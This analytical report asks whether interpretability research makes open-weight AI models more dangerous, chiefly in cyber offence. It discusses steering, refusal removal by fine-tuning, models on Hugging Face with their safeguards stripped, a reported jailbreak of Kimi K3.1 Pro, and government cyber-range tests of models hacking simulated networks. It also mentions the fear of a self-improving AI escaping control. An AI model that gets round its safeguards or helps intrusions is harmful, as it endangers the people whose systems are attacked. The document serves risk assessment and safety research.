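# Could advances in interpretability make open-weight AI models more dangerous in cyber offence and other domains?

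## Open-weight models, interpretability and uplift

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and alter because its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour by its internal workings, and the tools that research produces. Researchers outside the large AI companies can usually look inside a model only if they have its weights, so their interpretability work usually depends on open-weight models. The worry is that if researchers learn to find and adjust the parts of a model that produce a given behaviour, anyone who has downloaded the model could do the same to help them break into computer systems, build biological weapons or cause other harm. Judging this worry requires some knowledge of how these models work and a measure of harm that excludes what a misuser could have done anyway.

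### What publishing the weights changes

A language model is a very long calculation that takes in text and puts out a probability for each possible next word. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers in that calculation. During training, a program runs the model over vast amounts of text, compares its predictions with the words that came next, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. Nobody can tell what a given weight is for by looking at the list. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai announced in August 2026, has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

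With a closed-weight model, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and customers send text in and get text back. The developer can therefore watch for misuse, filter requests and answers, ban users, repair a safeguard after someone finds a hole in it, and switch the model off. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export two of its models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so in June 2026 it disabled both models for all customers worldwide.

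A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up the means to monitor use, control access, improve safeguards and withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities. People can copy the files, pass them on and run them on private machines. A developer can still slow the spread by taking down its own download page, as AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* points out, but existing copies keep working. Z.ai could therefore control GLM-5.3 only before release. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company held the weights back for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and meanwhile gave access only to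 selected security partners. It then published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them.

The properties that worry people also make open-weight models useful. A hospital or a ministry can run such a model without sending its data to anyone, adapt it to its own work, and keep using it unchanged even if the provider's plans change. AISI also lists safety research, including some of its own, as a benefit, because some experiments require access to the weights.

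### Neurons and features

A neuron is a basic computing unit in a model. It takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The output is called the neuron's activation, and researchers commonly say that a neuron "fires" when its activation is positive. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer uses the outputs of earlier layers.

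One neuron in Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, responds to Paris. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, found it by feeding the model phrases like "the location of Paris" and recording every neuron's activation at the city's name. They ranked the neurons by a score that rises with average activation and falls as activation varies more between phrases. The top-ranked neuron is in one of the first of the model's 28 layers, and it also ranked first when they wrote the city's name in other languages.

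A neuron that fires whenever Paris comes up may have no effect on the model's answers, so Yona and colleagues located candidate neurons for 200 well-known people, places and other subjects and interfered with them. When they reversed and tripled the signal of the Barack Obama neuron, the model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Donald Trump barely changed. Of the 200 neurons, 131, including the one for Paris, passed a check of this kind. The researchers also replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, "X", and switched on the neuron for the missing name. The right answer was then among the model's five most likely next words 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they switched on a neuron for a different subject. The same tests gave weaker and less consistent results in the six other models they tried, so not every model can be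 expected to have a single neuron for each city.

Many neurons respond to more than one thing. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes one in Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, that fires on the names of towns and cities anywhere in the world, a broad category but an easy one to understand. Other neurons fire on inputs with no apparent connection. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) gives the usual explanation, that a model has far more concepts to represent than neurons, so it uses combinations of neurons to represent them. In a toy example from *The Story So Far*, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread", so neuron 1 alone would not be enough to tell "cat" from "chair".

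A feature here means an internal pattern that stands for a recognisable concept, whether one neuron carries it or many do. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the field has no satisfying formal definition of the term, and researchers still dispute how often single neurons can be interpreted on their own.

### Reading a model and changing it

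A probe is a small classifier that detects a property of a text from a model's internal activity. To build one for Paris, a researcher labels sentences by whether they concern Paris, records the model's activity on each, and trains the classifier to predict the label from that activity. If it does well on new sentences, the activity carries information about Paris. Probes are simple and need little compute, but Sharkey and colleagues stress two weaknesses. Someone has to choose the concept in advance and find good examples of it, so a probe cannot discover anything unexpected. A probe also detects only a correlation, so the model may never use the information the probe finds.

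A sparse autoencoder does without labels. It is a second model, only two layers deep, which researchers train to split the first model's activity into features. Write *x* for the list of activations at some point in the model. The first layer, the encoder, turns *x* into a much longer list:

*f* = *g*(*W*(*x* − *b*₁) + *b*₂)

Here *W*, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are numbers set in training, and *g* is a simple function, traditionally one that turns negative values into zero. The second layer, the decoder, tries to rebuild *x* from *f*. Training rewards an accurate copy and also pushes most entries of *f* to zero, so that only a few active entries represent any given piece of text. Ideally, one entry is active for Paris and another for railway stations, and a person can label them by looking at the texts that activate them. But the copy loses some information. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers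 replaced activity inside GPT-4 with the output of a sparse autoencoder that had 16 million entries, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

Unlike probes and sparse autoencoders, which leave the model as it was, steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity while it runs. In its simplest form, the researcher multiplies a neuron's activation by a number α. Zero silences the neuron, a value above one amplifies its activation, and a negative value reverses the activation's sign. Yona and colleagues used steering when they suppressed the Obama neuron.

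In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The answer, Austin, requires an intermediate step, Texas, which the question does not mention. They traced 257 neurons that contributed to the answer, picked out 23 with clear descriptions and sorted these into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of a different state. In most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron from the capital-naming group made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. They acknowledge that someone might use the same technique to make a model produce harmful outputs, but they judge the work beneficial on balance.

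Being able to read a model's internal activity does not guarantee being able to change its behaviour. A probe may perfectly detect the concept of Paris in activity that has no effect on the model's answer. A person can also change the output by altering a pattern of activity without understanding why this works. Both reading and altering require access to internal activity, which someone with the weights has in full and a customer of a hosted service ordinarily lacks.

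Steering also cannot supply facts that a model never learned. The 63.3% that Yona and colleagues report covers only the 109 of 262 questions that the model already answered correctly when the name was visible. Steering the neuron gave the model access to facts that training had stored elsewhere in the weights.

### Willingness, skill and removed knowledge

Fine-tuning is further training that changes a finished model's weights to adapt it to a task or behaviour. It needs far less data and computing power than the original training. A travel company might fine-tune a model on its own correspondence so that the replies follow house style. Refusal training uses similar methods to make a model decline harmful requests. On a hosted service, it works alongside other protections, such as monitoring and user bans. The developer can no longer rely on those once the weights are public, and AISI notes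 that people who have the weights can often reverse refusal training easily.

Refusal is only one of the obstacles a misuser may meet. The model may also lack skill, or lack knowledge that its developer removed. A harmless request for a detailed plan for a week in Paris could fail in any of these ways. A model might be able to write the plan but refuse because its developer trained it to decline questions about travel. It might write a bad plan, with two museums booked for the same hour. Or it might have no information about Paris, because the developer left that material out of the training data (data filtering) or gave the finished model further training meant to make it lose that knowledge (unlearning).

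Refusal, missing knowledge and lack of skill need different remedies. If a model only refuses to help, removing the refusals is enough, without teaching it anything. Missing knowledge has to be supplied through documents or further training, unless the attempt to remove it only hid it. Lack of skill is harder to diagnose, because a poor result can mean that the model is weak or that the user has not got the best out of it. Drawing out ability that a model has but does not show by default is called elicitation, and it can make a model look more skilled without adding any ability. AISI thinks its own cyber tests of July 2026 slightly underestimated what open-weight models can do, because its testers made no special effort at elicitation.

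An interpretability tool might in principle make a model more compliant, make it better at hacking, or restore knowledge that the developer filtered out. But showing that a tool makes a model more compliant is not evidence that it can do either of the other two.

### Marginal uplift

Marginal uplift is the extra harm someone can do with a tool, compared with the best alternative they already have:

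marginal uplift = harm possible with the tool − harm possible with the best alternative

The idea entered the debate on open models largely through *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a Stanford-led paper from 2024. The paper proposed judging a release by how much risk it adds to what closed models and existing technology already pose. This keeps people from blaming a model for harm that a search engine would have made possible anyway, but the estimate of added risk depends heavily on the baseline.

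Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of it to elicit as much capability as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. For biology, they trained on tasks related to creating threats, with web browsing available. For cybersecurity, they used capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. These models did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that fell short of the company's "High" danger level. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have raised biological capability slightly. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level on most of the biology tests.

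The fairest baseline here is other downloadable models, and gpt-oss gave only a small uplift over them. The uplift would presumably have looked much larger if OpenAI had compared gpt-oss with a world without language models. The comparison with o3 is also flawed, because OpenAI can monitor o3 and cut off its users, so a somewhat weaker model without those controls may be more useful to someone planning misuse.

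That baseline also shifts with each new release. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability within weeks, without comparable evaluations. Ten successive releases can each add little to the one before but add a great deal together. Developers also often don't measure how much a release adds. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of the evaluation approaches the paper proposes, and most met none.

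The same subtraction applies to an interpretability tool, and the result differs for willingness, skill and removed knowledge. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July 2026 the model-sharing site hosted more than 6,500 models with labels indicating that someone had already removed their safeguards. Anyone content with one of those can simply download it. If, to use invented figures, making a model compliant costs ten dollars by existing means and one dollar with a new tool, the price drops by 90% but the misuser saves only nine dollars, so the tool adds almost nothing. A 90% saving would matter much more where the alternative is months of expert work, a large training run or a wait for the next generation of models, as it may be for someone who needs skill or removed knowledge.

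## The argument, premise by premise

The worry about interpretability and open-weight models rests on five premises:

1. Open-weight models have dangerous skill, or someone can give it to them.
2. Something still stands between a misuser and that skill.
3. Better interpretability removes this obstacle more cheaply than existing methods do.
4. The saving reaches people who would do harm and could not do it otherwise.
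5. Gains to defenders do not cancel the extra harm.

If all five hold, progress in interpretability makes open-weight models more dangerous on balance. If any one fails, the conclusion does not follow.

The premises also have to be about the same obstacle. If the obstacle is weak skill, the argument can't rely on interpretability making refusals easier to remove.

### What would make each premise false

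The premise about dangerous skill would be false if no open-weight model could help anyone do serious harm, even after the best fine-tuning available. In 2023 it was reasonable to think that none could. That year, Chan, Bucknall and colleagues warned in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* that cheaper fine-tuning would help malicious users. Their main example was a small group planning a chemical attack, but they conceded that the models of the time did not seem to help with one, and said their argument applied more to the next generation. A single release can make the premise true, and it then stays true because nobody can recall the weights.

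Interpretability has no obstacle to remove if a capable model that complies with harmful requests is already free to download, or if the main obstacle lies outside the model, such as the lack of a laboratory or of a way to launder ransom money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards from open-weight models, but that highly motivated attackers are a concern. Refusals therefore probably stop mainly people who would not have tried very hard. Even those people can download one of the thousands of models on Hugging Face that already have their safeguards removed.

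The claim that interpretability is cheaper gets harder to sustain over time, because an interpretability tool has to beat the methods available when it appears, and existing methods keep getting cheaper without interpretability. Chan and colleagues list several examples. LoRA cut the number of weights that a developer has to train when fine-tuning GPT-3 by a factor of about ten thousand, apparently with no loss of performance. Another technique combined LoRA with storing the weights less precisely, and needed a fifteenth of the memory.

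Training the tool also takes computing time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one kind, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers many layers at once, can take thousands of hours of chip time to train for a model with nine billion weights. That would deter most misusers if each had to train their own. But a research group can train the tool once and publish it for everyone else to download.

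Who benefits from the saving is a separate question from how large it is. An intelligence agency that can already afford months of expert work gains little from a cheaper method. A hobbyist who enjoys altering models and never attacks anyone may gain a lot, but does no harm with it. The premise requires that there be people who intend harm and who would fail without the tool but succeed with it. A gang that is already active also counts if the saving lets it do more damage than it otherwise could.

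The last premise fails if defenders gain at least as much as attackers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that cheaper fine-tuning might help governments monitor attackers and retaliate against them, which would give attackers more to lose, but they argue that the net effect still favours the attacker. They define risk as the product of hazard (how common and severe the sources of harm are), exposure to those hazards, and vulnerability to their effects. Their argument covers only hazard. If defenders used the same methods to find and repair security flaws, attacks could become more frequent while the total damage fell.

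### The fear of faster progress

The people who first argued that interpretability could do harm mostly worried that research meant to make AI safer would also make it more powerful, which is a different concern from the one in this report. Marius Hobbhahn responded to that worry, then familiar mainly from private conversations, in *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* (2022). Hobbhahn thought that most such research would improve safety more than it increased AI's power.

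Over the next year, several posts on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, set out the concern in public. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (Shovelain and McKernon, 2023) argued that interpretability research can increase AI's threat to human survival, because people can more easily improve a model they understand better, and the threat grows as AI becomes more powerful. Shovelain and McKernon were especially worried about an AI that could interpret itself, because it might then improve itself faster than anyone could control it.

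Their main example was DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, which showed how the size of a language model should grow with the computing power available to train it. DeepMind used the result to train a model that outperformed its competitors. The example shows that understanding can lead to better models, but it is a poor example of interpretability, because researchers can find this kind of scaling law by relating a model's size and training to its performance, without looking inside the model.

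Their other evidence is more relevant. They quote an earlier post, which Hobbhahn co-wrote, as saying that two papers on improving models gave Anthropic's research on "induction heads" as a core motivation. Induction heads are parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and predict that the same continuation will follow. So research on a mechanism inside existing models did give other people ideas for building better ones. But this is only two papers, and research can motivate a paper without leading to a more powerful model.

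Shovelain and McKernon also quote the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, whose argument does not depend on the length of that list. Soares expected that if interpretability became good enough to make a real difference to safety, it would start producing serious improvements in capability first. On this view, a tool's value for safety and its value for capability rise together. The scarcity of capability gains in 2023 would then not be reassuring, because the tools might not yet have been useful for much. But this also makes the claim hard to test until the tools are good, and even if both values rise together, they may rise at different rates.

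### How the fear of misuse differs

Shovelain and McKernon feared that leading developers would use new insights to build more powerful models than any before, but a criminal with a downloaded model doesn't need to advance the frontier. If a tool brought a year-old open-weight model up to the level of today's best closed ones, it wouldn't advance the frontier, but it would give many more people access to near-frontier AI without a developer monitoring their use.

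Which research seems risky also depends on whether the fear is of an AI that improves itself or a human who misuses a model. Shovelain and McKernon thought that a very detailed study of one specific model was relatively safe, because the findings were unlikely to apply widely. But if that model is a popular open-weight one, such a study could be the most useful kind for a misuser, because it describes the exact model they have. Shovelain and McKernon also considered it much safer to make AI understandable to humans than to make it understandable to AI. That makes sense if the danger is a self-improving AI, but tools that humans find easy to use are the concern when the danger is a human with bad intentions.

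A frontier developer applies a new interpretability insight to its next model, but a misuser can apply it to an old one. A tool published in 2028 would work on weights published in 2026, even if the developer believed they were safe at the time.

Part of the older argument carries over. If understanding a model makes it easier to improve, that presumably includes improving its hacking ability, which would support the premise that interpretability is cheaper. But the older argument doesn't support the claims about the obstacle or the people who would benefit. A leading AI company clearly has the money and motive to improve its models, but it is much less clear that there are many would-be attackers who lack only a cheaper way to alter one.

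### Who has made the misuse argument

Few sources state the misuse argument directly, and most of those do so briefly. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, discusses faster progress, then says in one sentence that people could use the same techniques for harmful purposes. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) treats misuse and acceleration as separate risks, and gives invasion of privacy and worse bias as examples of misuse. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) says in one line that interpretability tools could help people remove safety mechanisms.

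Barez and colleagues are more explicit, calling interpretability techniques "inherently dual-use" and warning that attackers could exploit published findings to get around safeguards. They add that steering can produce harmful behaviour as easily as suppress it, and that methods for correcting a model's factual errors can just as easily insert false information. These concerns are all about what a model will do or say with the abilities it has, so they are not reasons to think that interpretability would make it cheaper to teach a model to hack.

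The question came up more directly in August 2026, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with Dan Balsam, the chief technology officer of the interpretability company Goodfire. Goodfire was launching Silico, a $1,000-a-month service that uses AI agents to run machine-learning experiments for customers. The host, Nathan Labenz, said that an individual could hardly run Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights, at home, but that Silico would bring that kind of infrastructure to everybody. He asked how Goodfire would avoid hosting a rogue researcher with destructive plans.

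Balsam did not think the model's size offered much protection, since many companies already sell cheap access to Kimi. Fine-tuning such a model for bad purposes was "not very hard", and organised groups would pay a lot for the resulting capabilities. Balsam accepted that people could abuse Goodfire's own tools and described some guardrails against this. Balsam thought that removing a small model's refusals would harm nobody, but that doing the same to a highly capable agent with trillions of weights could cause real damage.

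This acknowledgement that the tools carry risks falls short of the full misuse argument, because Balsam did not say that interpretability makes harmful fine-tuning easier. The remark that such fine-tuning is already fairly easy counts against that argument, because a better tool would then save less effort. Labenz's question was also largely about infrastructure. A service that automated ordinary machine-learning research, without looking inside a model, could give a rogue researcher much of the same help.

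Nobody seems to have argued in detail that interpretability would make it cheaper to give an open-weight model a new dangerous skill. The closest claim is a suggestion by Sharkey and colleagues that understanding models better could help safety testers elicit dangerous capabilities through improved fine-tuning. If so, the same method should work for a criminal who has the weights. But they mention this as a possible benefit of future research and give no estimate of the saving. Eliciting an ability may also be much easier than adding one the model lacks.

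### How much a cheaper step is worth

Removing refusals and adding skill can differ enormously in cost, so it matters a great deal which one a tool makes cheaper. In this example, whose figures are all invented, a hacking campaign costs $500,000, divided as follows.

| Step | Cost | Saving if the cost halves | Saving as a share of the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals | $500 | $250 | 0.05% |
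| Training the model in the necessary skill | $100,000 | $50,000 | 10% |
| Operating the campaign | $399,500 | $199,750 | 39.95% |

The general rule is simple:

share saved = (cost of the step ÷ total cost) × fraction by which the tool reduces that cost

Removing refusals accounts for only 0.1% of this group's total cost, so even a free tool for doing it would save no more than that. Cutting operating costs by an eighth would save as much as halving the cost of training.

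The table is crude in at least two ways. A more skilled model might need fewer people to supervise it, so a tool that improved its skill could reduce operating costs too. But the group pays for training only once. If it used the same model for ten campaigns, it would spend about $4.1 million in total, and halving the cost of training would save 1.2% instead of 10%. If it then gave the trained model away, the next group would save the whole $100,000 training cost without any interpretability tool.

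A more serious objection is that averages are the wrong thing to look at. A small saving may matter very little to a group that would have attacked anyway and still be decisive for one that could not otherwise have started. Chan and colleagues make this argument about cheaper fine-tuning. They picture potential attackers spread along a line according to how much each would gain from an attack after paying for it. Those above zero attack, and a reduction in cost moves everyone up the line, so that some people who were just below zero are now above it. If *b* is what an attack is worth to someone, *c* is its cost and *s* is the saving, the new attackers are those for whom

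*c* − *s* < *b* ≤ *c*

How many there are depends on how many people are in that range. A 10% saving could add nobody, or it could add hundreds.

Upfront cost can matter more than total cost. For example, a group that has $60,000 and expects to cover its operating costs with what it steals could not afford $100,000 of training, but it could start if that cost were halved. Halving the $500 cost of removing refusals would not change whether it could start.

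The cost of removing refusals would matter more in a cheaper crime. If a model already had the necessary skill and the whole attack cost $600, of which $500 went on removing refusals, halving that cost would save about 42%. A tool might also replace expertise that the attacker lacks and cannot buy, in which case a percentage saving would be a poor measure of its effect. But people can download models whose refusals have already been removed. If they had to do the work themselves, this would be a strong argument for worrying about cheaper refusal removal.

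The argument about new entrants is stronger for skill, but it still needs evidence that interpretability lowers the cost. Chan and colleagues were writing about cheaper computation, and they regard the supply of training data as a major uncertainty. Someone who wants to train a model for an attack needs suitable examples or exercises, which cheaper computation does not necessarily provide. An interpretability tool would have the same limit unless it also reduced the amount of data needed. New entrants are also not all equally dangerous, and ten amateurs who can now afford to start may do less damage than one experienced gang that uses the money it saves to attack a few more companies.

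## What open-weight models can already do in cyber offence, and how far refusals hold them back

The baseline for any uplift from interpretability is what people can already do with open-weight models. In cyber offence, that grew quickly during 2026. The most detailed public measurements come from AISI, which tested leading open-weight models in July and December and met almost no refusals either time.

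### Four to seven months behind

To estimate how far open-weight models trail closed ones, AISI gave both kinds the same hacking tests. It matched each open model to the closed model with the most similar results, then counted the months between their release dates. The open models, both from Chinese companies, were Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

Most of the tests were short tasks, 70 in all, in skills such as finding flaws in software, attacking websites and working out what an unfamiliar program does. AISI sorted them by the experience a person would need: 18 suited someone technical but new to security, 25 someone with one to three years in the field, 19 someone with three to ten years, and 8 someone with more than ten. A model had five attempts at each task, each using up to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. GLM-5.2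 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing attack skills. One, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models in cyber offence. The headline figure of four to seven months therefore applies to GLM-5.2, while V4-Pro was further behind on this test.

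AISI gives the range results less weight, partly because it has few ranges and partly because it is hard to tell why a model stalls. The model may not know how to get past a particular step, or it may be unable to keep a long plan going. An interpretability tool that improved a model's knowledge of hacking would help only in the first case.

The gap had narrowed since AISI's internal tests of models from January to September 2025, when it was six to ten months. The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full-length run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Someone could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, but that helps little if the model gets stuck at the same place every time.

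The gap between open and closed models also limits how much a misuser would gain from an interpretability method that adds skill. Suppose such a method could raise the best open-weight model to the level of the best closed one. If the gap stays as it is and developers keep publishing weights, a misuser could get the same ability by waiting four to seven months and downloading a newer model for free. The method would therefore give only a temporary advantage over waiting, though a misuser could still do a lot of damage in that time, especially if defenders needed those months to repair their software.

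### From Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

In July, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and AISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

Kimi K3 did worse at exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. The test used 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the top US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice on the target, which is the most severe outcome on this test, while the best models did so for 20 of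 the 41 flaws on average.

Moonshot announced a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published its weights in November. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company said it had reduced the model's offensive cyber capabilities. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June.

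*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes the three new ranges used in the comparison, which have better security than The Last Ones. Doing Life is a small company network with antivirus software on every machine, and the model starts inside it. In Doing Life Advanced, the model starts outside with no passwords, and the only way in is through a vulnerable website that AISI deliberately exposed. The machines behind the website have up-to-date software, and user accounts have fewer privileges. Zero Energy is the hardest range. AISI planted no route through it, and a security review had found no known way in.

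| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | 3 of 10 attempts succeeded; average step 20 of 23 | 2 of 10 succeeded; average step 19 of 23 |
| Doing Life Advanced | 1 of 10 succeeded | None succeeded; the best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
| Zero Energy | None of 12 succeeded | None of 12 succeeded |

Both models had the same standard hacking tools and no internet access. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards but used Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot released it.

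These numbers are too small to rank the two models. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. The failures on Zero Energy don't rule out some chance of success either, since a model that could complete the range one time in ten would fail 12 times in a row about 28% of the time. But the similar average number of steps on Doing Life supports AISI's conclusion that the models are comparable. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, within the gap AISI had estimated in July.

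Moonshot's cuts evidently left a lot of hacking ability in place. They may have removed some skill, or only made the model less likely to show it. If the skill is still in the weights, someone might recover it through elicitation, which would be a more promising use of interpretability than removing refusals.

Each successful run cost about $42 in fees for the hosted model, but an attacker would pay for the failures too. If a failed run costs as much as a successful one, a completed attack costs about $140 on Doing Life and $420 on Doing Life Advanced. The figures may be higher, because a failing model can continue until it reaches its limit of 200 million tokens. Even so, the fees would be small for an attacker who could afford to run a campaign at all. Avoiding the host's monitoring would cost more, because the attacker would have to buy or rent machines that can run a model with about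 three trillion weights.

Closed models have since moved further ahead. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, succeeded in every completed run. According to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed ones in 2027. If that is right, models that can break into a network with no planted weakness will become freely available even without advances in interpretability.

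### When a model does not refuse

Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, so the testers did not need to alter it or get around its safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks either. In the July study, V4-Pro occasionally refused tasks, mostly ones that involved taking a program apart to see how it worked, but this hardly slowed the tests.

A simple calculation shows what follows for the misuse argument. Let *c* be the share of tasks that a model agrees to attempt, and *a* the share of those attempts that succeed. The share of all tasks that it completes is then *c* × *a*. If someone removes every refusal without changing the model's skill, *c* rises to 1, and the gain is

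(1 − *c*) × *a*

On Doing Life, Kimi K3.1 Pro never refused (*c* = 1) and succeeded in 30% of its attempts (*a* = 0.3). Removing refusals would therefore not produce more successful attacks. The remaining obstacle on tasks like these is skill, and raising *a* to 0.6 would double the number of successful attacks.

When Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), of the safety research organisation FAR.AI, asked Kimi K3.1 Pro directly for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, it complied only 0.3% of the time. But they report in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that its refusals were easy to defeat and that the model then helped with almost every request.

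The two sets of tests probably gave different results because the testers asked for different things. Attacking a practice network is ordinary work for a security professional, so a developer has good reasons to let a model help with it. An open request for help with a crime is easier to recognise. Refusals can therefore still stop a careless user who states a criminal purpose. They may matter more in biology, where fewer people have an innocent reason to ask for detailed instructions.

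### How much refusals hide

Refusals can make a knowledgeable model look harmless. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in two families of open-weight models: Meta's Llama 3, with 1 billion to 405 billion weights, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. Today's best models are far more capable, but few other studies have compared so many model sizes before and after removing their safeguards.

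They measured willingness and knowledge separately. To measure willingness in the cyber domain, they asked each model 516 harmful questions and used another model to judge whether each response complied. To measure knowledge, they used harmless multiple-choice questions on related topics and counted the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer, even if it would have refused to reply. They multiplied the two results (*c* × *a* above) to estimate what they call effective dangerous capability. The "safety gap" is how much this score rises when the safeguards are removed.

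For Llama 3, fine-tuning the models to comply had these effects on the cyber results:

| Weights | Correct answers before | Compliance before | Compliance after | Combined score before | Combined score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 36% | 3% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 3 billion | 40% | 3% | 50% | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 8 billion | 46% | 1% | 80% | under 0.01 | 0.35 |
| 70 billion (Llama 3.3) | 57% | 12% | 82% | 0.07 | 0.46 |
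| 405 billion | 62% | 5% | 87% | 0.03 | 0.54 |

The safety gap grew from about 0.20 in the smallest model to 0.51 in the largest, with a slight dip at 3 billion weights. Testing only the original models would have shown little sign of this growth, because their combined scores stayed close to zero at every size. Greater knowledge explains part of the growth. The rest comes from compliance, since after fine-tuning the largest model agreed to many more requests than the smallest did.

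The combined score probably understates the difference between small and large models. Each multiple-choice question has four options, so random guessing would get about 25% right. The smallest Llama model's 36% is only about 11 points above that, yet the calculation counts all 36 points as knowledge.

Fine-tuning made the models much less likely to refuse but added almost no hacking skill, since the share of correct answers changed by at most two percentage points. We would expect this result if refusal and skill are separate obstacles.

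The smallest Qwen model helps test the argument about models that do not refuse. It complied with 73% of the harmful cyber questions before fine-tuning, so there was little refusal to remove. After the same kind of fine-tuning, it complied with 64%, and its combined score fell from about 0.25 to 0.21. Trying to remove its refusals made the model slightly less useful for misuse.

Dombrowski and colleagues also found that a method derived from interpretability research damaged the quality of a model's answers less than fine-tuning did. This advantage may shrink as models grow. On a set of harmless trivia questions, fine-tuning lowered the quality score of the smallest Llama model by 22 points and that of the largest by only 5. Someone misusing a very large model might therefore lose little answer quality by fine-tuning it instead.

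The study is weaker evidence of what people could do with these models. Answering multiple-choice questions about computer security is far easier than breaking into a network, and the researchers acknowledge that their score may be too high if models do worse on dangerous questions than on harmless ones. They also tested only ordinary refusal training, and a more tamper-resistant safeguard might have left a smaller gap.

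### Models that come without safeguards

Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that users had fine-tuned to remove safeguards. The July 2026 count of more than 6,500 is lower, but this is weak evidence of a decline because both counts depend on how uploaders label their models and which labels the person counting looks for.

The two counts also don't measure danger. A site like Hugging Face often holds many versions of the same model, and a small model that agrees to everything may still be useless for a serious attack. By the calculation above, a model with *c* = 1 and *a* close to zero completes almost nothing. One highly skilled model without refusals matters more than thousands of weak ones, and anyone can already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, a skilled model that attempted every attack AISI set it.

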